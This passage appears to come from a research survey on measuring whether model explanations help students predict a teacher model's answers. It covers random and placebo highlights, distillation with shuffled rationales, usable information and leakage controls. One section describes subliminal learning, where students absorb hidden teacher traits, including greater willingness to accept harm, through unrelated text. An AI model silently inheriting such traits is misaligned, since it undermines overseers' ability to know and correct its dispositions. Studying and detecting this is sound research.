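Pruthi and colleagues also trained students on randomly highlighted words. These highlights contain no information about the teacher, so any improvement must come from the training procedure or from chance. The table compares the random highlights with the highlights that encode the teacher's answer and with attention explanations.

| Student and training | No explanations | Random words | Answer-encoding words | Attention |
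|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, multitask learning, 4,000 reviews | 71.1% | 75.8% | 77.4% | 78.1% |
| BiLSTM, multitask learning, 8,000 reviews | 85.1% | 86.4% | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| BiLSTM with attention, multitask learning, 4,000 reviews | 85.8% | 86.0% | 85.5% | 87.4% |
| BERT, multitask learning, 4,000 reviews | 93.6% | 94.1% | 93.4% | 96.0% |
| BERT, attention regularization, 1,000 reviews | 91.5% | 90.6% | 82.8% | 93.9% |

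In the first row, random words produced a gain of 4.7 points, compared with 7.0 for attention explanations. One possible reason is that having to predict the highlights, even unpredictable ones, keeps a small network from memorizing its few examples.

The answer-encoding words did even better in that row. The student has to predict the teacher's answer to predict whether the highlights fall in the first or second tenth of a review, so it may simply have had extra training on that prediction. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that these highlights do not outperform training without explanations. That holds for most of their students, but this one appears to be an exception.

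The evidence that random words affect accuracy is weak. Pruthi and colleagues mark the 78.1% for attention as significantly different from the result without explanations, but not the 75.8% for random words. However, they mark a smaller improvement in the same column, to 74.8% with another attribution method, so the missing mark does not show that random words had no effect. For the BERT students and the BiLSTM with attention, random words changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction. Attention explanations led to higher accuracy than random words in every comparison. These results suggest that highlighting random words can sometimes produce a sizeable gain, and that the gain over random highlights better measures what an attribution contributes than the gain over no explanations.

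Crowdworkers who had studied random highlights predicted the teacher's outputs with 75% accuracy, better than those who had studied attention or LIME highlights. The difference was not significant, with only 30 workers in all. No group studied the reviews without highlights, so we can't tell whether any of the highlights helped.

Research on distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, provides more evidence that explanations can help a student that doesn't understand them. The training resembles that of a student in a simulation study, which learns from a teacher's answers and written explanations. But distillation studies usually score the student on correct answers rather than on agreement with the teacher, so they provide only indirect evidence about simulation gains.

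Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained small language models on commonsense questions. GPT-2 trained on the answers alone got 63.1% of the questions in one dataset right. Adding a short rationale by a larger model after each answer in the training data raised this to 70.9%. When the researchers shuffled the words of every rationale into nonsense, GPT-2 still scored 69.6%. The shuffled rationales didn't describe anyone's reasoning, yet they preserved more than four-fifths of the gain.

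The effect of shuffling depended on the position of the rationale. In these runs the student answered before giving a rationale, so it could not use the rationale to work out the answer at test time. When the rationale came before the answer, shuffling cut GPT-2's score to 34.6%, far below its score without rationales. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that the student then has to learn to write a coherent rationale as well as answer the question. They also found that a few key words per rationale, chosen by integrated gradients, were as useful as the full text, while words chosen by a simple measure of similarity in meaning gave almost no gain. The student seems to have benefited from vocabulary that connects the question to the answer, whatever argument the words originally formed.

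Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using step-by-step records of a standard search algorithm. Models that learned from mazes paired with the records of different mazes performed about as well as models that learned from the correct records, and better on unfamiliar types of maze.

Swapped reasoning did less well in a similar experiment with arithmetic word problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on solutions to other problems answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, compared with 100% for models trained on the right solutions. They did well mainly on short problems. On problems longer than any in training, their accuracy fell to about 17%, close to the 15% a model would get by always answering zero. Models trained on the right solutions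 correctly answered 83% of the easiest longer problems and 58% of the hardest.

When Puduppully and colleagues tried a milder kind of damage, shuffling 10% of the training material, the models did about as well as those trained on clean solutions, even on the longer problems. Yet none of the solutions these models wrote passed an automatic check of each step. The researchers add that a model may still have done useful reasoning internally when its written solution is invalid.

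Explanations that lead to wrong answers can also help a student. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's average score rose from 30.7% to 43.8% after training only on a weaker model's solutions that ended in wrong answers. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that wrong-answer solutions written by a stronger model could be better training material than correct solutions written by people. The proposed reason is that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own output. In both cases, the student got the right answer more often than its training examples did. A simulation test scores the student on matching the teacher's answers, so it would count the student's correct answers as failures wherever the teacher was wrong. With an accurate teacher, however, most of the improvement would appear as a simulation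 gain.

The results vary by task. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), training with incorrect reasoning gave the best answers on one question-answering dataset, correct reasoning on another, and no reasoning on a third. The distillation studies show that a trained student's improvement is poor evidence that an explanation is true, unless students who receive scrambled or mismatched explanations improve less. They do not show that the truth of an explanation is irrelevant, since correct reasoning worked best on one of the datasets.

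### Traits hidden in the teacher's text

Text written by a model can also affect a student through patterns that no reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the same model on the numbers alone. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that such students chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found similar transfer through code and chains of thought about mathematics.

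Gisler and colleagues showed that ordinary sentences can also transmit a trait. Their teacher preferred a particular animal and paraphrased sentences about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. The researchers discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning or mentioned the animal. Students trained on paraphrases from a teacher that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The effect was almost as large, at 18 points, when the sentences insulted dolphins. It was weaker for other animals and not significant for owls.

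In simulation, a trained student's own answer counts as its prediction of the teacher, so its score rises if it picks up the teacher's habits, even if nothing it read described them. Suppose a teacher tends to answer "yes" when unsure, and its explanations never mention this. A student might pick up the same tendency from the wording of the explanations and agree with the teacher more often. The researchers would then credit the explanations with revealing how the teacher decides.

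No published study appears to have tested whether this contributes to a simulation gain, so its role there is an inference. The closest evidence is from *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026). The researchers trained two versions of a language model, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. Both versions wrote step-by-step solutions to the same science and general reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. Students built on different models learned from these solutions and then faced decisions in which reaching a goal risked harming someone.

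The students picked up their teachers' tendencies, even though nothing in the solutions concerned decisions about avoiding harm. Among the students built on Qwen2.5-7B, the one taught by the cautious version avoided harm in 59% of cases, while the one taught by the other version did so in 31%. Part of the signal was in the about 2% of the text where the two teachers would have chosen different words. Leaving this text out of training narrowed the gap from 28 points to 20, and for another student from 23 to 10. A gap remained when a third model rewrote the solutions.

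These solutions are much like the explanations that students receive in simulation tests. But Tang and Yen compared students of different teachers, whereas a simulation gain compares a student that received explanations with one that received only answers. The answers themselves might carry some of the signal.

The effect may also be uncommon. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied transfer through number sequences in models trained with LoRA, a method that leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The effect was weak when the addition was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended on the opening instructions. In one experiment, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 13% when given none. Tang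 and Yen's students also used small trained additions, so their result may have the same limits. The effect as these studies describe it would not occur in a prompted student, because reading an explanation does not change the student's parameters.

Researchers could look for hidden traits in a simulation test by training a student on the teacher's explanations of unrelated questions. If the student still became better at predicting the teacher, the content of the explanations could not be the reason. Inspecting the student's parameters may also help. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that ranks words by how strongly they match the changes training made to a student. Among 12,688 English words, the method ranked the hidden trait first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. A tendency to answer "yes" when unsure would be harder to find this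 way, because no single word names it.

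## How a faithful explanation can fail to help a student

An explanation can be completely accurate and still leave a student no better at predicting the teacher's outputs. An extreme example is a printout of the teacher's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network turns inputs into outputs. Pruthi and colleagues note that the full set of weights could count as a complete explanation, and a reasonable one for a simple model with few parameters. For a network like BERT, the printout would contain about 110 million numbers, and nobody could predict the teacher's label for a film review by reading them. But a student program that loaded the numbers into a copy of the network would match the teacher on every input.

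The explanation is the same in both cases, so its faithfulness cannot account for the difference in gain. Pruthi and colleagues consider the program's perfect score an apparent bug in their test. To avoid it, they accept only explanations in a form people can understand, and they include students that cannot copy the teacher's weights because their design is different. Chen and colleagues, who want explanations that people can use, describe weights as perfectly faithful but little help for simulation.

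### Information a student can use

The printout shows that a simulation gain measures only the information that a given student can use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines this kind of information mathematically and gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages are nearly useless to anyone with limited computing power, but in Claude Shannon's classical theory they contain as much information about the opponent's plans as the decrypted text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them.

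The definition starts from a set V of prediction methods that are available to the observer. Each method f takes some information x and assigns a probability to every possible outcome y. The uncertainty that remains for the best method in the set is

H_V(Y | X) = lowest value, over all f in V, of E[ −log₂ f[x](y) ]

The usable information that X provides about Y is the amount by which X reduces this uncertainty. In a simulation test the student already has the input, so what matters is how much the explanation adds to it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls this usable conditional information. If Y is the teacher's answer, X the input and E the explanation, it is

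I_V(E → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, E)

Like the simulation gain, this measure compares predictions with and without the explanation, but in bits rather than correct answers. Suppose the best available method gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right and is always 70% confident. It has 0.88 bits of uncertainty left per question. If explanations raise both figures to 90%, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the explanations supplied 0.41 usable bits per question.

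Unlike Shannon information, usable information can increase through computation alone. Decrypting a message makes its contents usable without adding anything to them. Similarly, if someone studied the weights of a bank's model and reported that it counts three conditions, the report would contain nothing that wasn't already in the weights, but only the report would help a loan applicant.

Usable information also depends on what the student could already do. If V contains the teacher's own function and the teacher always gives the same answer to the same input, the best method in V predicts every answer without an explanation. H_V(Y | X) is then zero, so even a perfectly faithful explanation adds no usable information.

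Xu and colleagues require V to include the option of ignoring the extra information, so the usable information can never be negative. Real students don't always make the best use of an explanation, and they can do worse with one than without it. The formal measure can also be negative for single cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) interprets a negative value to mean that the model would have predicted better by ignoring the input.

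### More examples, smaller gains

The best method in V helps a trained student only if the student finds it, which takes examples. Pruthi and colleagues measured how this affects the gain in question answering. Their teacher found answers in passages and explained them by linking phrases in the question to phrases in the passage that refer to the same thing. For a question about who voices Mabel in the cartoon *Gravity Falls*, the explanation links "mabel" to "Mabel Pines". The student, a BERT model, learned to direct its attention from each question phrase to its match. It was scored by F1, which measures the word overlap between its answer and the teacher's.

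With 250 training examples, explanations raised the student's score by 7.9 points, from 25.0 to 32.9. With 4,000 examples, they raised it by 2.9 points, from 52.6 to 55.5. With 16,000 examples, there was no gain. The explanations came from the same teacher and the same method throughout, so there is no reason to think they became less faithful as the training set grew. The student also still had room to improve, since it scored only 61.6 with 16,000 examples. Explanations written by people showed a similar decline, from a gain of 8.4 points with 500 examples to 5.0 with 2,500.

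An earlier theory of machine learning suggests why a faithful explanation can fail to help a student. In *A new learning paradigm*, Vapnik and Vashist (2009) proposed training a student on examples together with a teacher's explanations, comments and comparisons. They called this "learning using privileged information" because the student has the teacher's extra material only during training. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015) writes each training example as a triplet of an input, a label and an explanation. The trained student in a simulation test receives triplets of the same form, with the teacher's answer as the label.

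Vapnik and Vashist worked with support vector machines, which classify examples by drawing a boundary between two groups. When the groups overlap, no boundary puts every example on the right side, so the algorithm has to estimate a "slack" for each training example, which is how far that example may violate the boundary. Estimating the slacks slows learning. *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (2014) considers an oracle that reveals every slack. With N examples, the distance from the best possible classifier normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but with the oracle it shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A student with the oracle could therefore learn from 100 examples what would otherwise take 10,000.

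No such oracle exists, so Vapnik and Vashist's algorithm uses the teacher's hints as a substitute. For instance, a hint that a case is unusual could stop the student from changing its decision boundary to fit that case.

If the two error rates are exactly 1/√N and 1/N, the gain from perfect hints is

gain = 1/√N − 1/N

The gain is 9 percentage points with 100 examples, 1 point with 10,000 and 0.1 points with a million. The hints are equally good each time, but the gain shrinks because the student without hints catches up.

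The theory accounts for the direction of Pruthi and colleagues' result but not its size, since a BERT student does not use explanations the way a support vector machine does. Accurate hints also don't always speed up learning. According to *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (2023), Vapnik and Vashist derived the faster rate for hints that a low-dimensional class of functions can capture. Hints may also help by letting a teacher correct the student's idea of which examples are similar, as Vapnik and Izmailov describe in *Learning Using Privileged Information* (2015). This may be closer to what linked phrases do.

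One could also measure explanations by how many training examples they save. A rough interpolation between the published scores suggests that a student with 250 explained examples did as well as one with about 590 unexplained examples, and that a student with 4,000 explained examples did as well as one with about 6,300 unexplained examples. By this measure, the explanations saved more in the larger training set, about 2,300 examples instead of 340, even though they raised the student's score by less. With 16,000 examples, the saving disappears along with the gain in score.

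A student can also have too few training examples to benefit from explanations. When Pruthi and colleagues trained a student with multitask learning on human annotators' marks, the marks helped only when it had more than 600 reviews to train on, because it first had to learn to find the marked words. A small gain can therefore mean that the student has not yet learned to use the explanations or that it no longer needs them, and a test with a single training size cannot distinguish the two.

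### Human students

People in these studies learn from a few dozen examples at most. In Pruthi and colleagues' study, crowdworkers each studied 40 highlighted film reviews before predicting the teacher's answers for 20 new ones. They did no better with attention highlights than with random ones.

The study was too small to show that attention highlights don't help people. If the 30 workers formed three equal groups, each group made 200 predictions. Even if every worker had the same ability and all the highlights were equally useful, two groups could easily differ by up to 9 points by chance. The BERT student with 1,000 training reviews gained only 2.4 points from attention explanations, and the crowdworker study would probably have missed an effect that small.

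Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from undergraduates, but divided them among five explanation methods and two kinds of data. The method that combined explanations from the other four raised accuracy on tabular data by 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −10 to +11. The true effect could therefore have been a large benefit, a large harm or nothing.

Memory also limited what these students could learn. In the forward test, they studied 16 explained examples and could not look back at them while making predictions. Some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. The method that compares inputs with typical cases lowered accuracy by 2.6 points in this test, which was not a significant change, but it helped in the counterfactual test, where the explanation was on the screen. Hase and Bansal suggest that such explanations may help only when people see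 them next to the input. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) tried to reduce the problem by alternating between learning and testing.

People also bring their own expectations. Pruthi and colleagues suspect these interfere most when a model is nearly always right, because the student must then set aside a sound judgement of the review to predict a few odd mistakes. A program trained as the student has fewer such biases, but it can still stand in reasonably well for people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compares trained programs with human participants, including those in Hase and Bansal's study, and reports that the programs did relatively well with explanations that helped people and worse with those that didn't.

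### The same evidence in different formats

Hong and Roth produced several kinds of explanation with one attribution method, which changes parts of a passage and measures the effect on the teacher's answer. In one example, the teacher is asked who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805 and answers "Arthur Woolf". The sentence version quotes the most influential sentence, which describes Woolf's invention and patent. The word version gives only the most influential word in that sentence, "Arthur". A third version gives both, and in a fourth, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the evidence as a fluent sentence. The table shows how many percentage points each version added to the accuracy of a prompted student, GPT-5-mini.

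| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Rewritten evidence | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The word version may be as true as the sentence version. "Arthur" could well be the word that most influenced the answer, but knowing this doesn't help a student predict how the teacher will answer a different question about the passage. The quoted sentence may contain the answer to that question, which is especially useful to a student that cannot see the passage.

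The version with both the sentence and the word contains everything in the sentence version, yet it helped less with all three teachers. A student that made the best use of its information could have ignored the extra word, so this loss must come from how GPT-5-mini read the explanation. The rewritten version also helped much less than the quotation. In the Woolf example, the rewriting dropped the statement that he invented his method in 1804, which the student might have needed for a later question.

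Changing the student also had a large effect. When Hong and Roth used DeepSeek-R1, another language model, as the student, the gain from the sentence explanations of Llama's answers was 3.9 points instead of 16.9. The gain from Llama's chains of thought fell much less, from 24.0 points to 17.9.

The sentence explanations did not help a student trained on Llama's answers, and they added little or nothing for students trained on Mistral's (0.0 points) or Qwen's (0.2 points). When Mistral was the teacher, which of its self-explanations helped more depended on whether the student was prompted or trained. The prompted student gained 18.4 points from chains of thought and 2.8 from explanations that Mistral wrote after answering. The trained student gained 3.3 points from the chains of thought and 4.3 from the later explanations.

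Hong and Roth also checked whether the teachers whose explanations helped prompted students most were the ones who helped trained students most. The two rankings agreed best for chains of thought. They agreed less for attributions, and in some cases were negatively correlated. Each comparison used only three teachers and two closely related scores, so these correlations are weak evidence. The gains show more clearly that ranking explanations by one student's score cannot be ranking them by faithfulness, because another student's scores can reverse the order.

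### Questions the explanation does not cover

A true explanation may also be irrelevant to the test inputs. One of Hase and Bansal's reviews described "a bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", and the model classified it as positive. An explanation method called Anchor gave the rule that the model will very probably answer "positive" when the word "bittersweet" is present. In the edited review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet", and the model answered "negative". The rule could be accurate, but it doesn't apply to reviews without that word. After seeing explanations from the various methods, students correctly predicted the model's answer in 7 of 13 cases, and no method improved on their earlier predictions.

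If an explanation bears on a share s of the test inputs, raises accuracy by g on those inputs and has no effect on the rest, then

simulation gain = s × g

If an explanation raises the student's accuracy by 30 points on the cases it applies to, and those cases are a tenth of the test, the overall gain is 3 points. If it also misleads the student on the other cases, lowering accuracy there by 3.3 points, the overall gain is about zero.

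Chen and colleagues found that relevant questions are hard to write. They asked language models for follow-up questions whose answers a reader could confidently guess from an explanation. On a set of general-knowledge questions, human annotators judged that the explanation implied an answer to only 59% of the follow-ups. They left the others out of their accuracy score and measured how varied the questions they kept were, since an explanation could otherwise score well while applying only to a narrow range of questions.

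Researchers can disagree even about relevance. In the hummingbird example, Mayne and colleagues object that the student has to know what the teacher thinks a dollar bill weighs. Chen and colleagues, who devised the example, count the answer as predictable because they allow students to fill such gaps with common knowledge.

Relevance may have contributed to the best-known negative result in this field. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) tested four kinds of explanation on two small language models, which answered yes-or-no questions about scenarios such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. Each scenario had five blanks, which the researchers filled with different phrases. GPT-4, the prompted student, saw ten explained examples of a scenario and then predicted the probability that the model would answer "yes" to a new, unexplained version.

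Mills and colleagues scored the predictions by KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the model's actual ones, so lower is better. Without explanations, GPT-4 averaged 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With explanations, its averages ranged from 0.09 to 0.10 for the first model and from 0.08 to 0.10 for the second. No method reliably helped, including attention and integrated gradients, which had helped many of the students that Pruthi and colleagues trained.

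Mills and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. They chose the scenarios where generalizing from one version to another was most difficult, and they filled some blanks in the test questions with phrases that never appeared in the examples. An explanation could truthfully describe how a model responded to one phrase without showing how it would respond to a new one. The format may also have mattered, because GPT-4 received the attributions as lists of 25 important words.

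Later results were more positive. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations helped students predict the answers of all 18 of the newer models they tested. But the students predicted answers to close variants of the explained input, so the improvement may be due to both an easier test and better explanations.

### Teachers that change their answers

A student cannot reliably predict a teacher that answers the same question differently each time. Suppose a teacher in effect tosses a coin to decide some cases and truthfully explains this. Students will predict half of these answers correctly with or without the explanation, so the gain is zero.

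More generally, let c be the average probability that the teacher gives its most common answer to a question. A student that knew every most common answer would have an accuracy of c. If b is the accuracy without explanations, the highest NSG that any student can be expected to reach is

ceiling = (c − b) / (1 − b)

This is the score of Mayne and colleagues' ideal student, which is 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. If the baseline were 70%, teachers with these ceilings would give their usual answer about 93% and 97% of the time, so a little inconsistency lowers the ceiling considerably. Inconsistency can also distort comparisons between teachers. The two models had nearly the same measured NSG, but Qwen's was 46% of its ceiling and Gemma's was 38%.

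Asking students for probabilities avoids part of this problem. Suppose a student predicts the coin-tossing teacher's answers with 90% confidence, then lowers its confidence to 50% after reading the explanation. It still gets half the answers right, but its average penalty under the logarithmic score that defines usable information falls from 1.74 bits to 1 bit. The score used in *ALMANACS* would also improve, because it compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's.

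### Interpreting a gain of zero

An explanation can affect a student's answers and still produce a gain near zero, because help on some questions can cancel harm on others. Hong and Roth's word explanations of Llama's answers lowered the student's accuracy by only 0.3 points, but the student went from wrong to right on 58 of 1,204 questions and from right to wrong on 62.

An accurate statement can lead the student to a wrong prediction. In one example, the teacher was asked who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür, a Mongol ruler. Without an explanation, the student correctly predicted that the teacher would answer "El Temür". It then read the teacher's chain of thought, which stated that El Temür had supposedly poisoned a different man, Kusala, after a banquet with Tugh Temür. The student changed its prediction to "no answer", apparently because it concluded that the question was based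 on a mistake, but the teacher still answered "El Temür".

Mills and colleagues argue that an explanation that is both faithful and complete must make the teacher predictable. If so, a gain of zero on a test with room for improvement counts against the claim that the explanation is both. But the result does not show which property is missing, and an explanation of a single decision is rarely complete. The argument also assumes that the student can use the explanation, and a person given a printout of the teacher's weights could not use it to predict the teacher.

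Researchers can test this last assumption by giving the student an explanation they know is true. Mills and colleagues built an artificial teacher that scored the five phrases in a scenario, multiplied each score by a fixed weight and added up the results. Without explanations, GPT-4's predictions of this teacher had a KL divergence of 0.54. A rough description of which phrases mattered reduced it to 0.30, and the exact weights with the scores of the familiar phrases reduced it to 0.16. GPT-4 could therefore use a good explanation of a simple teacher, so the negative result is unlikely to be due to a general inability to learn from explanations. But GPT-4 might still have failed to use true explanations of the language models, whose behaviour is more complicated.

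Checking which predictions changed also helps interpret a gain of zero. If the student made the same predictions with and without the explanation, the zero gain is little evidence about whether the explanation was true. It is stronger evidence against the explanation if it clearly implied different answers, the student adopted them, and a consistent teacher's answers differed from them as often as they matched. In that case the explanation was wrong about how the teacher would behave on those inputs, though it might still be true of the decision it was meant to explain.

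## Controls that narrow what a gain can mean

A student can gain from explanations because they leak answers, supply facts about the task or act as extra training material. Researchers have designed controls for each of these causes, but most controls address only one, so what a gain can mean depends on which controls the experiment included.

### Taking the explanations away

The simplest protection against leakage is to remove the explanations before the test, as Pruthi and colleagues do with their trained students. They contrast this with an earlier game by Treviso and Martins, in which an explainer passes a message to a student during the test. The student can score perfectly if the message is just a code for the answer, such as a full stop for a positive review and a comma for a negative one. Removing the explanations prevents this because the student has no message to read at test time.

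The student may still have learned more about film reviews, benefited from the extra training task, or picked up the teacher's habits from its wording. Hong and Roth face this limit when they use trained students to check their results with prompted students. Training on the teacher's chains of thought helped students predict new answers, and Hong and Roth say this improvement is hard to attribute to leaked answers alone. But both of their students had to write out reasoning during the test, and only one had learned to do so from the teacher's examples. That student may have become better at finding answers in passages.

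### Adjusting for leakage

If the student has to see the explanation during the test, researchers can try to adjust the score instead. Hase and colleagues use their test for leakage, in which the student sees only the explanation, to divide the explanations into two groups, and calculate a gain for each:

LAS₀ = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without, for explanations that do not leak

LAS₁ = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without, for explanations that leak

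LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

LAS stands for Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability. Both groups count equally, however many explanations each contains.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise the student's accuracy from 70% to 98%, while the other 100 lower it from 60% to 55%. The ordinary gain is 0.9 × 28 − 0.1 × 5, or 24.7 points. LAS is (28 − 5)/2, or 11.5 points.

The adjustment can reverse a comparison. On commonsense questions, Hase and colleagues' student predicted 92.3% of one model's answers when it could read explanations the model had written to fit its answers, and 90.1% of people's answers when it could read explanations people had written. The human explanations nevertheless had the higher LAS, at 14.7 compared with −1.3 for the model's.

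Pruthi and colleagues doubt that averaging the groups solves the problem. LAS is undefined if every explanation leaks, because one group is then empty, and it can be high if all but one leak. In the example above, suppose that 999 explanations leak and still produce a gain of 28 points. Half of the score then depends on the student's prediction for the one remaining explanation. LAS is 64 points if that explanation corrects the prediction (LAS₀ = 100), 14 if it doesn't change whether the prediction is right (LAS₀ = 0), and −36 if it makes a right prediction wrong (LAS₀ = −100).

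The leaking group is a problem even when both groups are large, because the leak itself may produce that group's gain. In the original example, LAS is positive only because of the leaking group. Reporting the two gains separately would show that the non-leaking explanations made the student worse.

The sorting is also unreliable. Three of the researchers checked it by doing the student's task themselves on 600 examples. They could name the answer from the explanation alone in 87 of the 214 cases that the automated student had classed as not leaking. The automated student probably also classes some explanations as leaking when they don't, since guessing among three possible answers is right about a third of the time and each correct guess counts as a leak.

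Even with perfect sorting, the gain could still come from facts about the task. For instance, the chain of thought about the Office of Eastern Medicine was about a different question from the one the student had to make a prediction about, so it could be useful without leaking anything.

### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no information about how the teacher decided. For attributions, randomly marked words can serve as the placebo. Subtracting the placebo's gain from the real explanation's gain leaves the part that depends on which words the method chose. For one of Pruthi and colleagues' student models, that part was only 2.3 of the 7.0 points that attention explanations added.

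Researchers can test the experiment itself with highlights that encode the teacher's answer. If these highlights score well, the experiment rewards leaking the answer, and a high score for any other explanation is hard to interpret.

Hong and Roth compared real sentences with random ones for Llama-3-8B. The choice of sentence accounted for 12.5 points of the 16.9-point gain. When the explanation also named the most influential word, the choice of sentence accounted for 4.9 points of an 8.9-point gain.

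The placebo shows that the choice of sentence matters, but it does not show whether the student benefits from knowing what the teacher relied on or just from the facts in the sentence. Quoting the top three sentences instead of one raised the average gain across three teachers from 13.8 points to 16.9, although the added sentences had less influence on the teacher. This is consistent with the student using the explanation as a source of text, but it is weak evidence because three influential sentences are also a more complete explanation than one.

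A better placebo for a prose explanation would be an equally sensible explanation that comes from a different source and supports the same answer. Random words would not work because a student would ignore them, and the comparison would show only that readable text helps more than nonsense.

### Students of different designs

A gain found with one student may be due to a quirk of that student, so Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over several. The students need to differ in design, not just in settings such as size and learning rate. When the researchers varied the settings of a single design, the rankings of attribution methods were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.95. Between students of different designs, the average correlation was 0.65 with attention regularization and 0.47 with multitask learning.

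Mayne and colleagues used five prompted students: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The ranking of 18 teachers by how helpful their explanations were was similar across students (a concordance of 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement), but the size of the gains differed. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. The difference remains after normalizing, with an NSG of 34% for Qwen and 23% for Gemini. Gemini, the stronger student, could probably infer without explanations some of what Qwen learned from them.

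Using several students doesn't control for a weakness they all share. When a teacher gave the same answer to both inputs, all five students often predicted that it would change its answer. Without explanations, Qwen3-32B made this mistake 38.8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 17.2%. With explanations, the figures fell to 20.4% and 11.8%. Mayne and colleagues describe this as explanations correcting an error in the students. But a convincing argument for the original answer could persuade a student that the teacher would keep it, whether or not the argument accurately described the teacher's reasoning.

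### Test inputs from real data

Mayne and colleagues also control how the test inputs are chosen in their main experiment. The 18 teachers come from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They answered questions from seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, personal income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of an original and a counterfactual input.

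For all but the moral dilemmas, the researchers sorted numbers such as age into ranges, then selected records that differed from the original in at most two features and had a mix of recorded outcomes. Earlier methods had changed one feature at a time, which can produce impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues tried such a method, it produced a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later, and a senior executive with a very low salary. A teacher's response to an impossible patient may be weak evidence of how it makes ordinary decisions, and students could fail to predict that response even if the explanation was accurate.

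Changing one feature at a time is still better at separating features that usually occur together, though it produces some strange inputs. The "real" inputs also include synthetic employee records and moral dilemmas generated by a program.

The gains ranged from 3.8 points for the smallest Qwen 3 model (65.7% to 69.5%) to 10.8 points for Gemma 3 4B (70.4% to 81.2%), or from 11.0% to 36.5% in NSG. Larger models gave more helpful explanations within the Qwen 3 family, but the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed no clear trend. The average NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes questions and only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from all the Gemma 3 models made students' predictions worse.

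These gains cannot come mainly from students learning the right answers. Where the datasets record an outcome, the teachers' answers matched it only about 58% of the time. A student that always answered with the recorded outcome would therefore have matched the teachers less often than the students did without explanations (about 71%). The explanations could still have taught the students something general that would help them predict any similar model, such as how language models tend to weigh a patient's age against their cholesterol.

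Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested how much the choice of inputs affects the gain. Their teachers, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, answered yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge. Language models wrote three sets of follow-up questions, and four more sets came from specific kinds of edit, such as changing "a car" to "a sports car" in "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" or "all birds" to "some birds". On average, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker prompted student by 30 to 32 points and that of a stronger one by 15 to 16. The weaker student usually gained most on questions with a substituted word, while changes such as "all" to "some" produced some of the largest gains for the stronger student.

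Part of the weaker student's gain may come from answering more often. On one set of questions, it matched the teacher only 40.5% of the time without explanations, below the 50% expected by chance. This is probably because it could decline to predict, since Hong and Roth report separately how often the students guessed. If declining counted as an error, an explanation could raise the score just by making the student confident enough to answer.

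The 28 people in the same study had to guess every time. They predicted GPT-4's answers with 61.4% accuracy before seeing explanations and 63.4% afterwards. That is a difference of 14 predictions out of 700, which could well be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. Hong and Roth do not claim that the explanations were faithful.

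### Swapping the source

The swap control replaces the teacher's explanation with one from another model. Mayne and colleagues used it to test whether any plausible explanation would have helped their students as much. They took explanations only from models outside the teacher's family that had given the same answer as the teacher to the original question. If the answers differed, a swapped explanation might argue for an answer the teacher never gave, and would then mislead the student for reasons unrelated to which model wrote it.

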